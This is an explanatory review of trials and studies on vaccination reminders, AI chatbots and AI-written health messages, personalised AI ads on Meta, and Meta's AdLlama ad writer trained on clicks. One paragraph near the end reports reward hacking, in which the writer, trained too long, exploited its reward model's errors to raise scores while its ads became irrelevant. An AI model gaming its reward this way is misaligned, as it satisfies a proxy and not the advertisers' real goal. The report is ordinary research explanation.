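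A reminder and an argument also address different obstacles. Saccardo and colleagues divide behaviour change into forming an intention and acting on it. People who already want the booster may forget about it or put off booking, and a reminder with a link helps with both. An argument mainly helps people who have not yet decided to get the booster.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of patients intend to get the booster and a quarter of those do so within four weeks, giving an uptake of 12.5%, close to the real figure. An argument that persuades two more patients in every hundred adds only half a percentage point to uptake, because only a quarter of them will get the booster in time. A reminder that raises follow-through from 25% to 27% adds a full point without changing anyone's intentions. A survey of intentions would detect only the argument's effect, much as such a survey missed the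 effect of the Swedish payments.

Several results fit this explanation. In the 2021 trial, reminders raised vaccination by 2.3 points more among patients with a recent flu shot, who were presumably more willing to be vaccinated, than among those without one. In the booster study, a link to one pharmacy chain raised uptake by 0.51 points more than a link to a website listing many locations (95% interval 0.02 to 1.01), perhaps because it left patients with less to decide. At CVS, Milkman and colleagues found that the best message suggested a specific time and place for the appointment, based on the patient's last vaccination there. It was the only message that clearly beat the basic reminder after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The message that countered misinformation with facts came last. But free rides to CVS did not help, so making vaccination easier does not always raise uptake.

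The right message may also depend on the patient. Mitesh Patel, a physician at the hospital group Ascension Health, argues in a commentary quoted by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, that hesitant people often react emotionally to the vaccine's risks and benefits, whereas apathetic people have hardly thought about it. A prompt might be enough for an apathetic patient but not for a hesitant one. In the booster study, every patient had already accepted a first course of vaccination, so there may have been relatively few firm opponents to persuade.

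The remaining explanation is that the arguments worked, but too weakly for the trial to detect. *Field Testing the Transferability of Behavioral Interventions*, a 2023 conference talk by Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, reports that intentions averaged 3.99, with a standard deviation of 1.99, among online participants who read the simple reminder. The additional wording therefore raised intentions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the invented example, that shift would raise the share of patients who intend to get the booster from 50% to about 58%. If a quarter of the newly persuaded followed through, uptake would rise by two percentage points. The interval for the factual messages ends at about 0.9 points, so the trial rules out a gain that large.

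But this calculation depends on how many patients already intended to get the booster. If 80% had intended to, and overall uptake were the same, the expected gain would be only about 0.8 points, which the trial could have missed. If the factual messages' real advantage were as small as the gap between the best and worst CVS texts, the trial would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Small effects are normal for this kind of campaign. Kappes, Toma and colleagues (2023), in *Using communication to boost vaccination*, reviewed evaluations of eight large programmes to promote routine vaccinations and reported significant gains of 0.59 and 0.16 percentage points in two of them. They advise agencies to expect smaller effects than those in academic studies.

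The UCLA Health data therefore rule out large benefits from the survey-backed wording, but cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. They also cannot show whether the arguments failed to persuade patients or persuaded patients who then did not act, because the researchers recorded vaccinations but not intentions. Asking a random sample of patients about their intentions a week after the text would have helped separate these possibilities.

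## AI chatbots and AI-written reminders in health

Rater panels often score AI-written health messages at least as highly as human-written ones, but few studies measure whether anyone acts on them.

In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) asked 60 students in China to rate messages promoting vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. The messages covered 17 topics, such as side effects, stigma and convenience, that earlier interviews had found to influence young Chinese women's decisions. For each topic, the students read a message written by a person, a message of up to 100 words written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and a baseline message. They rated how strongly they agreed that each message was persuasive on a seven-point scale.

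GPT-4's message scored clearly higher than the human one on four topics: side effects, stigma, the example set by admired groups, and how many other people get vaccinated. The human message scored higher on convenience, and the other 12 differences could be chance. On three topics, including the science behind the vaccine, the baseline message scored higher than both, perhaps because the attempt to persuade was too obvious in the other two. Xia and colleagues published test statistics rather than average scores, and they did not correct for making 17 comparisons, about one of which would probably look significant even if GPT-4 and the human writers were equally good. The convenience result is the most likely to be a false positive, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, compared with 0.3% or less for each of GPT-4's wins. If it is real, it may matter more than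 the other four, because reminders raised uptake more than arguments did in the booster trials.

In *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence*, Tropea, Marcus and colleagues (2026) wrote 37 texts reminding patients to take their antidepressants, then had GPT-4 write 46 more using those as examples. In January 2025, 181 American adults who said they took antidepressants for depression each rated about half of the texts, from 1 to 5, on how much each would have helped them remember their medication. After adjustment for the content of the texts and the characteristics of the raters, the AI-written texts averaged 3.12 and the human-written ones 2.88, a difference of 0.24 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.36).

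Humans wrote the two highest-rated texts but also the five lowest-rated, so GPT-4's texts scored better on average. Three of the five lowest-rated texts told patients to contact a pharmacist or another health professional. The two highest-rated texts praised patients for looking after their health, much as one of the UCLA Health booster texts did. Online participants had liked that praise too, but it produced no detectable gain in vaccinations.

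Tropea and colleagues write that a randomised trial will determine whether patients' preference for AI-written texts leads them to take their medication. The trial has no results yet. They described it as under way in July 2026, and Power's *Incentives + Reminders for Depression*, a listing for prospective participants, shows it as recruiting, with places available until March 2029. According to MedPath's *Antidepressant Adherence for Depressed Adults in Primary Care*, which reproduces the trial's registration, the researchers will compare personalised daily texts, texts combined with financial incentives, and usual care. They will track adherence with a wireless pill bottle and prescription records. The trial doesn't assign AI-written and human-written texts to separate groups, so its main comparison can show whether reminders work but not whether AI-written ones work better. If the researchers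 choose each day's text at random, they could also compare how often patients open the bottle after each kind.

### Three minutes with a chatbot

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV Vaccination Intentions*, followed people for longer. Between March and May 2025, they randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Each parent had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who had not received it or whose vaccination status was unknown.

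One group saw no message. Another read about 600 words on the vaccine from their country's health authorities, and the text stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. Parents in the other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given the parent's main reason for hesitating. One chatbot wrote in the model's default style, while the other was more conversational and kept its replies to three sentences. For the main outcome, parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within 12 months. Their average rating before the experiment was 27.

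ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a medical news summary, reports most results in points but gives the default chatbot's immediate effect only in standard deviations (0.48), which converts to about 12 points.

| Difference in stated likelihood of vaccinating, in points | Immediately, against no message | Immediately, against official material | After 45 days, against no message |
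|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | +13.5 | – | +5.9 |
| Default chatbot | about +12 | about −1 (could be chance) | no clear difference |
| Conversational chatbot | +8.4 | −5.1 | no clear difference |

Both chatbots look persuasive when compared with no message. Compared with existing official material, which costs nothing more to use, the default chatbot has no detectable advantage and the conversational one does worse. In *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Scheffler quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, as saying, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." It is a fair test for a clinic that currently sends parents nothing and has to decide whether a chatbot would help. But it can't show that the benefit comes from AI, since 600 words of ordinary text had at least as large an effect.

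Even a comparison with official material can favour one side. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, by Xu and colleagues, compared conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, with a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to an early version of Sehgal and colleagues' paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), the conversations raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 4 points more than the brochure for sons and 3.5 points more for daughters. However, parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while the conversations lasted 12 minutes on average. The advantage may therefore have come from the extra time rather than from anything the chatbot did.

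Sehgal and colleagues removed that problem by setting the same minimum time for everyone, but this probably helped the official material, because many hesitant parents would leave a government web page within seconds outside a study. In the preprint, parents stayed with the default chatbot about 70 seconds longer than others stayed with the official text, so a chatbot might hold attention better when people are free to leave. But ReachMD notes that fewer parents in the chatbot groups completed the session. If those who left were the most reluctant, the chatbots' effects would look larger than they were.

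This trial also allows a rare comparison between ratings of AI-written text and its measured effects, because parents rated the effectiveness of what they had just read or discussed. In a preprint analysing 930 of the parents, Sehgal and colleagues report that the official material scored highest, followed by the default chatbot and then the conversational one. The immediate effects on parents' intentions came in the same order. A random ranking of three items would match one time in six, so this is weak evidence that ratings predict effects. Parents also found the default chatbot more empathetic than the official material, so a panel asked about empathy instead of effectiveness would have chosen that chatbot over the official material.

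### Intentions fade, and vaccinations are hard to count

Much of the gain in intentions disappeared within weeks. The official material's advantage over no message fell from 13.5 points to 5.9 by day 45. At day 15, intentions were still higher than in the no-message group by roughly 6 points among parents who had read the official material and roughly 4 points among those who had talked to the conversational chatbot. They were not higher among parents who had talked to the default chatbot, although its immediate effect had been larger than the conversational chatbot's. This difference between the chatbots in the published results is probably noise. It would be surprising if the weaker chatbot had the more lasting effect, and in the preprint the two chatbots' effects at day 15 were almost identical, at 2.8 and 2.4 points, with neither clearly different from zero.

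Guntuku also says that reading the CDC page had a longer-lasting effect than talking to the chatbot. The preprint supports this for the conversational chatbot but not clearly for the default one. At day 45, the official material led the default chatbot by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the gap could easily be chance. The material's effect was statistically significant and the default chatbot's was not, but that does not show that the two effects differed.

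None of the messages detectably increased the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated, at either 15 or 45 days. Almost none of the American parents clicked a link to book a pharmacy appointment, with rates in the preprint between zero and about 2% in every group. Both results were weaker than the immediate change in intentions suggested.

However, the trial was too small to show whether the chatbots changed uptake. In the preprint's analysis of 671 parents at day 45, the estimated gains in vaccination were 3 percentage points for the default chatbot, 2 for the official material and 1 for the conversational chatbot. Each estimate had a standard error of about two points, so the default chatbot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

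The larger published sample is still too small to reliably detect a gain of one percentage point, roughly what text reminders achieved for COVID-19 boosters. The spread of the answers in the preprint implies that about 9% of parents reported a vaccination. At that rate, a trial with 1,297 parents in four equal groups would need a true gain of about six percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if every parent answered the final survey. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point gain, the trial would need about 13,000 parents in each group.

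The timing also made an effect hard to find. Parents gave their intentions for the next 12 months, but the researchers stopped asking about vaccination after 45 days. A parent who planned to raise the vaccine at a check-up in the autumn would have counted as unvaccinated. MedPath's copy of the trial's registration does not list vaccination among the outcomes, which suggests the researchers planned the trial mainly around intentions.

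### A Chinese trial that recorded vaccinations

A trial in China reported a much larger effect on behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They randomly assigned parents by school class, with 180 classes in total, to a chatbot or to usual care, which was the existing local promotion of the vaccine. The chatbot used GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. Parents could use it at any time for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days.

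A parent met the main outcome if, during those two weeks, the daughter received an HPV vaccination or had an appointment for one. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for appointments because China has no unified booking system. Hou and colleagues report vaccinations and appointments separately.

| | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
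|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment made | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either of these (main outcome) | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |

About four-fifths of the parents who met the outcome in the chatbot group had only an appointment, and the trial ended too soon to show how many kept it. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which took part in the research, nevertheless announced the result under the headline *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*. Parents also knew whether they had been given the chatbot, which may have made some of them keener to report an appointment. The verified vaccinations avoid these problems. Their 17-to-1 split between the groups is very unlikely to be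 chance, even if classmates influenced one another somewhat, but the gain was only 1.2 percentage points.

Sehgal and colleagues' trial would almost certainly have missed a gain of that size, so the two trials do not contradict each other on vaccination, but they do differ on intentions. Chatbots raised intentions in Sehgal and colleagues' trial with no detectable change in behaviour, whereas Hou and colleagues found a change in behaviour but no detectable effect on willingness.

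The parents' starting points may explain much of this. More than 70% of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, while those in Sehgal and colleagues' trial rated their likelihood of doing so at 27 out of 100 on average. The Chinese parents may have mainly needed help acting on a decision they had already made. Their chatbot could tell them about prices, eligibility, where to go and how to book, and many asked about these. Booster reminders may have worked in the same way. A researcher who judged the Chinese chatbot by stated willingness would have rejected it as useless, much as one who relied on the Swedish data on intentions would have rejected the payments.

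Access to the vaccine also differed. The Chinese families had to pay about $48 a dose themselves for a domestic vaccine, or $183 for an imported one that protects against more types of the virus. Many preferred the imported vaccine, which was in short supply. These obstacles probably kept vaccinations down, and Hou and colleagues suggest they help explain why half of the parents in the chatbot group consulted a professional but so few went further. The obstacles may also have made a chatbot with practical information more useful. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where vaccination is free and routine in schools. Sehgal and colleagues add that people in China trust AI more than twice as much as people in the three countries they studied.

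Length of use is not a very convincing explanation. The Chinese parents had access for two weeks, but the typical user logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum conversation in Sehgal and colleagues' trial. However, the Chinese parents could choose when to use the chatbot, and they asked a median of 12 questions.

The most important doubt is how much of the effect came from the chatbot rather than from repeated reminders. Parents in the chatbot group received the link several times in two weeks, while the usual-care group received no matching reminders. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds. At CVS and UCLA Health, ordinary text reminders raised booster uptake by about one percentage point, close to the gain in verified vaccinations in this trial, although the vaccines and health systems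 were very different. To isolate the chatbot's contribution, a trial would have to send the control group links to an ordinary web page on the same schedule.

Hou and colleagues also found that 11.7% of the most engaged users met the outcome, compared with 5.5% of the others. They present this as evidence that the chatbot worked, but parents who were already planning a vaccination had more reason to keep asking about it. Smokers' ratings of anti-smoking ads have the same problem.

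### Later studies

A later study in Hong Kong checked receipts for flu vaccinations. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave 45 people aged 65 or over a month's access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. After three months, 15 of them had been vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 people in a comparison group. The researchers took the comparison group from a separate study of health behaviour instead of assigning people at random, so those who agreed to try the chatbot may have been more interested in the vaccine. Chatbot users also answered an extra survey about their intention to get vaccinated, which could have acted as a reminder. The odds of vaccination were 2.7 times as high in the chatbot group, but the 95% interval ran from 1.01 to 7.35, and one fewer vaccination in that group would probably have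 made the result statistically insignificant.

A registered trial is better designed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of receiving any information. Epistemonikos' *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University Students in Improving HPV Vaccine Awareness, Intention and Vaccination Rates* (2025) describes a plan to assign female university students and parents of junior high school girls to a chatbot, scientific videos, both or neither. The main outcome is the vaccination rate, so the trial would measure behaviour rather than intentions. The registration contains no results.

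## Personalised AI-written ads on Facebook and Instagram

Panels and real audiences seldom see the same AI-written text. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to one set of AI-written ads from an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts in place of human raters), a survey panel of 800 people, and Facebook and Instagram users. The researchers concluded that the panel's preferences did not reliably predict how the ads performed. This is more direct evidence about AI writing than the vaccination trials provide, but it is imprecise. Each version reached only about 600 people on the platforms, whose software influenced who saw it.

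Earlier studies of tailored AI ads mostly relied on surveys. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), for example, extends a study in which ads that an LLM had tailored to readers' personalities did about as well as human-written ones. El Fraihi and her co-authors wanted to know whether tailoring would still help on a platform that selects each ad's audience.

### Writing and choosing the ads

The researchers gave 20 articles from *The Guardian* about travel, cities and culture to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1. They asked for short Facebook ads aimed at women, men, adults aged 18 to 24, and adults aged 55 or over. At first the models tailored the ads unevenly, and some ads showed no clear tailoring, so the researchers picked out three recurring styles and requested each explicitly.

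Linguistic personalisation changes the tone or the form of address. An ad for older adults about the GR20, a difficult hiking trail in Corsica, began "Fellow adventurers (55+): Ready for a life-changing experience?" Conceptual personalisation adds a theme that the article lacks but the model associates with the audience. For example, an ad for women called every step of the trail "a testament to resilience and empowerment". Contextual personalisation selects something already in the article that is likely to appeal to the group. One ad for young adults opened with "Tired of feeling burnt out?" and mentioned the writer's recovery on the trail.

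The models produced 720 personalised ads and 60 for a general audience. GPT-4o then scored each ad from 1 to 5 on persuasiveness, relevance to the audience and faithfulness to the article. Its persuasiveness score covered clarity, strength of argument, credibility and the call to action. The researchers combined the three scores, with persuasiveness counting for 60%, and chose the best ads for just one article, about the GR20.

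GPT-4o scored ads that included its own, and it had written seven of the 12 personalised ads that the researchers selected. An even split among the models would have given it four. GPT-4o may have written the best ads, its scores may have favoured its own style, or the uneven split may be due to chance. It is also hard to check its scores against field results, because the ads with low scores never ran. Testing whether LLM judges can predict live results in general would require studies with many more ads.

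### Three verdicts on the same ads

The researchers ran a separate live test in the United Kingdom for each of the four groups, using Meta's A/B testing tool. Each test compared five versions of an ad: the picture alone, the picture with the general-audience text, and the picture with each of the three personalised texts. Each version had a budget of €20 a day for three days. They set the campaigns to maximise engagement, meaning interactions such as likes, comments, shares and saves.

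The panel had about 200 people from each group, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Each person saw the four ads with text and chose the one that appealed to them most, the one that would appeal most to people like them, and the one they would be most likely to engage with online. They could also state no preference.

In the table, cells with four figures list results for women, men, young adults and older adults, in that order. The judge's scores are averages for each style across all 20 articles.

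| Version | Judge's persuasiveness score | Panel's choice as most likely to engage with (%) | Users who engaged on Meta (%) | Cost per engagement (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | – | – | 26, 21, 24, 13 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 |
| General audience | – | 37.3, 39.8, 36.1, 14.5 | 21, 22, 20, 19 | 0.14, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 |
| Linguistic | 2.79 | 14.4, 8.5, 18.3, 27.5 | 27, 20, 26, 14 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.10, 0.16 |
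| Conceptual | 2.98 | 15.9, 19.4, 16.8, 28.0 | 26, 24, 22, 20 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.13, 0.14 |
| Contextual | 2.90 | 14.9, 20.4, 19.3, 17.0 | 25, 21, 21, 19 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.16 |

Women, men and young adults on the panel all preferred the general-audience ad by wide margins on all three questions. In the live test, that ad had the lowest engagement of the five among women and young adults, and came second among men. El Fraihi and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the panel's stated preference did not correspond to any measurable difference in performance.

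The judge's scores predicted engagement no better. It gave linguistic ads the lowest average score for persuasiveness, and among the texts that ran, it gave the linguistic one the lowest overall score for both young and older adults. Older users did engage with that text least, but young users engaged with it most.

The older adults gave different answers about themselves and about their peers. For themselves, they most often chose the conceptual ad, which had the lowest cost per engagement in their live test and the best chance of winning in Meta's simulations (46%). When asked about people like them, 37.5% chose the linguistic ad and 23.5% the conceptual one. In the researchers' statistical model, linguistic personalisation was the only style that significantly reduced engagement in this group. The researchers conclude that older adults' own preferences matched the platform's assessment,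 while their judgements about their peers favoured the least effective style.

People showed a clear preference when asked about their peers, at roughly 75 to 47, but not when asked about themselves. About 56 said they would be most likely to engage with the conceptual ad, and 55 chose the linguistic one. The conceptual ad led on personal appeal by about 57 to 45, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

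The researchers also report that personalised ads were generally more cost-efficient, and suggest that Meta's algorithm favours them. In every group, a personalised ad had or shared the lowest cost per engagement. But there were three personalised texts and one general-audience text, so even if the texts were equally good, a personalised one would be cheapest in all four groups about 32% of the time. Of the 12 personalised ads, six cost less per engagement than the general-audience ad, three cost the same and three cost more.

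### How a delivery algorithm separates the audiences

Meta's tool splits the target audience at random into separate groups and makes each group eligible for one version of the ad. If everyone in each group then saw their version, the test would be a true experiment.

A budget of €20 a day reaches only a small part of each group, and Meta's delivery algorithm, the software that decides which users see an ad, selects that part. Each time an eligible user could see an ad, Meta runs an auction among advertisers. The winner depends on the bid, the ad's quality, and a prediction of how likely this user is to respond to this ad. The prediction uses both the ad's text and the user's past behaviour, so two texts can win auctions for different people. Early results then feed back into the predictions. UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, explains that if women are not clicking on an ad, the algorithm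 will show it to even fewer women. The test therefore compares the people the algorithm picked for one version with the people it picked for another, and the difference in their responses reflects both the text and the selection.

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives an invented example in which ad targeting makes the worse ad look better. An advertiser compares an ad based on words with one based on numbers, using an audience of poets and quants. The words ad raises response by 12 points among poets and 31 among quants. The numbers ad raises it by 8 and 29, so the words ad is better for both groups. But the algorithm shows the numbers ad mainly to quants, who respond more strongly to both ads. If quants make up 42% of the people who see the words ad, its average effect is 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31, or about 20 points. If they make up 74% of those who see the numbers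 ad, its average effect is 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29, or about 24 points. The advertiser would choose the worse ad and could not detect the mistake from the results, because Meta does not report which users are poets.

In real tests, different ads have also reached different audiences. In 2018 Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests and compared their audiences on 86 measures, most of them taken from the numerical profiles Meta uses to target ads. In 22% of comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation.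 The figure was only 0.16% in Meta's other kind of test, which compares users eligible to see a campaign with a randomly chosen group who are not.

Researchers often overlook the problem. Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used these tests and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments. El Fraihi and colleagues avoid this error. They warn that their results reflect both the text and the delivery of the ads, and they do not treat those results as estimates of how far personalisation persuades an individual.

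Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, argue that the tool's uneven delivery is intentional, since advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with the algorithm running. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) similarly defines the quantity of interest in its own ad test on the social network X as an ad's performance with the audience the platform selected for it. This makes sense for an advertiser choosing between two drafts, but it doesn't help in judging a panel, because the panel read the text and couldn't predict which users the algorithm would select.

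Statistical adjustment for age and gender does not solve the problem either. Two 60-year-old women who saw different ads may still differ in their interest in hiking, which may be why the algorithm selected them. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, explain that adjusting for the audience itself introduces bias, because the ad partly determines its audience. They propose adding a third version of the ad, which looks identical to the first but carries the second ad's wording in hidden data that only the algorithm reads. Any difference between the two identical-looking ads then comes from delivery, and the rest of the difference between the original two ads comes from the text that people see. They tried this on Meta with a phrase aimed at women. Women made up 34.5% of the audience without the phrase and 36.6% with it hidden in the data, but the standard error was 1.8 points,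 so the difference could easily be chance.

A simpler precaution is to change the campaign's settings. Burtch and colleagues found much less imbalance when campaigns aimed for awareness instead of sales or similar actions. They found no clear imbalance in 20 tests that also had matching budgets and audiences, used one fixed image per version and showed each person an ad about once. El Fraihi and colleagues matched the budgets and schedules but asked Meta to maximise engagement, which may have led the algorithm to show each text to different kinds of people.

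### Measuring the effect of text on delivery

El Fraihi and colleagues also tested how the text affects delivery. They used the same ads but let Meta show them to adults of any age or gender in the United Kingdom. Each text ran in 30 identical copies for 12 hours, with a link to the article and a general image. The table shows the median share of the audience that belonged to the stated group.

| Ad written for | Group measured | Picture only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
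|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Young adults | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Older adults | Aged 55+ | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

The two largest shifts in the intended direction were about eight percentage points. Addressing women directly moved delivery towards women, and the contextual ad about burnout moved it towards young adults. Two of the three texts written for older adults reduced their share of the audience by about six points, and the third made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that Meta's system already did not associate the article with older users, and that the extra cues made the ad seem even less relevant.

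These shifts are probably less certain than the published significance tests imply. Those tests assume that users are independent, but an algorithm's choices tend to be correlated over a few hours. In their own campaign, Pal and Susarla found that assuming independence understated the standard error for women's share of the audience by a factor of about five. A correction that large would make even the eight-point shift towards women compatible with chance. The right correction is probably smaller here, because each copy of an ad reached fewer than 200 people. Researchers could estimate it from the variation among the 30 copies. The 1.5-point shift towards men is too small to rely on in any case.

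The live tests fixed the target group, so Meta's algorithm could not shift delivery in the women's test towards men. But the delivery tests suggest that the algorithm responds to differences as small as a few words in how an ad addresses the reader, and it could do the same when choosing which women see each ad.

### Whether the panel was wrong

Even with identical audiences, the live tests could have detected only large differences. Suppose two versions each reach 600 people, and 22% of them engage. The variance is the share who engage times the share who don't, 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. Dividing by 600 gives the variance of one version's engagement rate. Doubling that to account for the other version and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points for the difference. The true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or about seven points, to have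 an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance.

A seven-point gain on 22% would increase engagement by almost a third. Advertisers can profit from much smaller gains, and Meta has trained an ad-writing model to achieve such gains. If the panel's favourite were two points better than another version, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in eight. Detecting it reliably would take about 6,700 people per version. The tests found no significant differences among women, men and young adults, but tests this small would usually find none whether the panel was right or wrong.

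The raw engagement rates are weak evidence that the panel chose badly. Across the three groups that preferred the general-audience ad, the personalised versions together drew about 2.3 percentage points more engagement than that ad, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 4.5. The lower end of that range is uncertain because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages. The calculation also assumes that the algorithm showed each version to a similar audience.

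The researchers' regression does not test this comparison. Its coefficients compare each text with the picture alone, and because the model lets effects vary by age and gender, the main coefficients describe younger men, not the average user. The regression also appears to combine all four live tests, since it has 12,586 observations and the tests reached 12,720 people in total. An older woman in the women's test would then count as an older adult who saw a linguistic ad, even though her ad was addressed to women.

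This may partly explain why the regression and the raw rates disagree about older adults. In their own test, 14% engaged with the linguistic ad and 13% with the picture alone, so the text did no harm by that comparison. The regression, however, implies that the linguistic ad lowered engagement among older men from about 14% to 9%. The gap is larger for the general-audience ad, where the regression implies that about 10% of older adults engaged and the raw figure is 19%. In the raw data, the linguistic ad does look five or six points worse than the other texts, which is a bigger difference than chance alone would usually produce.

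Even that gap may come from delivery. The linguistic ad reached 718 older adults and the contextual ad 543, yet each drew about 100 interactions at €0.16 each. The algorithm apparently showed the linguistic ad to a larger, less responsive audience for similar money. The older panel members' judgement about their peers therefore looks mistaken if an advertiser counts interactions per person reached, but harmless if the advertiser counts interactions per euro, because the two ads did equally well on that measure.

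All the ads came from one travel article, so the study provides very little evidence about other subjects. A call to hike a mountain trail may suit some age groups better than others, regardless of how a model words it. The texts were also similar, and several promised escape, challenge or transformation. Panel members saw four of them side by side, where an opening such as "Women, escape the everyday!" stands out, while a Facebook user saw one version among posts from friends.

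Liking an ad is also different from being persuaded by it. The ads invited people to read an article, but the live test counted reactions to the ad itself, and counted a sarcastic comment the same as an admiring one. Among women, men and young adults, the picture without any text drew about as much engagement as the pictures with text, so engagement is unlikely to show which words persuade. The tests also lacked a no-ad control group, and counting how many people went on to read the article would have been a better measure of whether the ads worked.

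## Training an ad writer on clicks at Meta

An advertiser who doubts that a panel can predict live results can train a model on those results instead. Meta trained AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' copy for Facebook, on the click-through rates of past ads, then tested it with nearly 35,000 advertisers. The test was far larger than El Fraihi and colleagues' study of personalised ads and measured the behaviour of real users. But no panel judged the same ads, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well panels predict live results.

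AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool in Meta's advertising software. An advertiser enters ad text, the tool suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses which to run.

### From past ads to a reward

Meta trained earlier models behind the tool to imitate example rewrites, each paired with the original ad text. A larger language model wrote some of the rewrites and people wrote the others, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". Imitation teaches a model what a competent rewrite looks like, but not which rewrites people click on.

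To train a model beyond imitation, AI developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They pay raters to compare pairs of answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Meta used the same procedure but replaced the raters' choices with click-through rates.

The comparisons came from an older feature that let advertisers enter several texts of their own for one ad. Meta collected about seven million pairs of ads that had the same image and targeting and differed only in their main text. People had written all of these texts, and each version had appeared at least 2,000 times. The version with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner.

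The reward model gives each text a score, r. In Meta's formula, the probability that text 1 beats text 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded winners as closely as possible.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time. Raters did about as well in O'Keefe's comparison of health and other messages (58%), though the two tests are too different to show whether clicks or raters predict better. Chance explains part of the low figure. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each appears 2,000 times, the worse one will record the higher rate about 36% of the time. Meta's researchers also attribute the difference in click-through rate within each pair to the wording, although the delivery algorithm may have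 shown the two versions to different people.

In the last step, the writing model produces a rewrite and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then makes small changes to the writing model to raise its expected score. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original version, and a second that grows with the length of the text, because the model tended to produce longer ads.

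A campaign choosing once between two drafts would gain little from a predictor that is right 57% of the time. The predictor can be more useful in training, which makes small adjustments over a very large number of texts, so a slight tendency to favor better wording can add up while random errors largely cancel out.

When Meta trained the writer for too long, its scores kept rising but its ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The reward model had systematic errors, which do not cancel out, and the writer had begun to exploit them, a problem researchers call reward hacking. To choose a version of AdLlama from before this decline, Meta checked the writer's progress with another reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of texts.

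### The ten-week test

Meta randomly assigned 17,217 advertisers to AdLlama and 17,632 to the latest imitation model, then followed them for ten weeks. The two groups created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

The click-through rate was about 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama, or two more clicks for every thousand times an ad appeared. This is a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%. These figures adjust for differences between advertisers, such as past click-through rates, budgets and industries. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative increase of 13%. AdLlama very probably raised clicks, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

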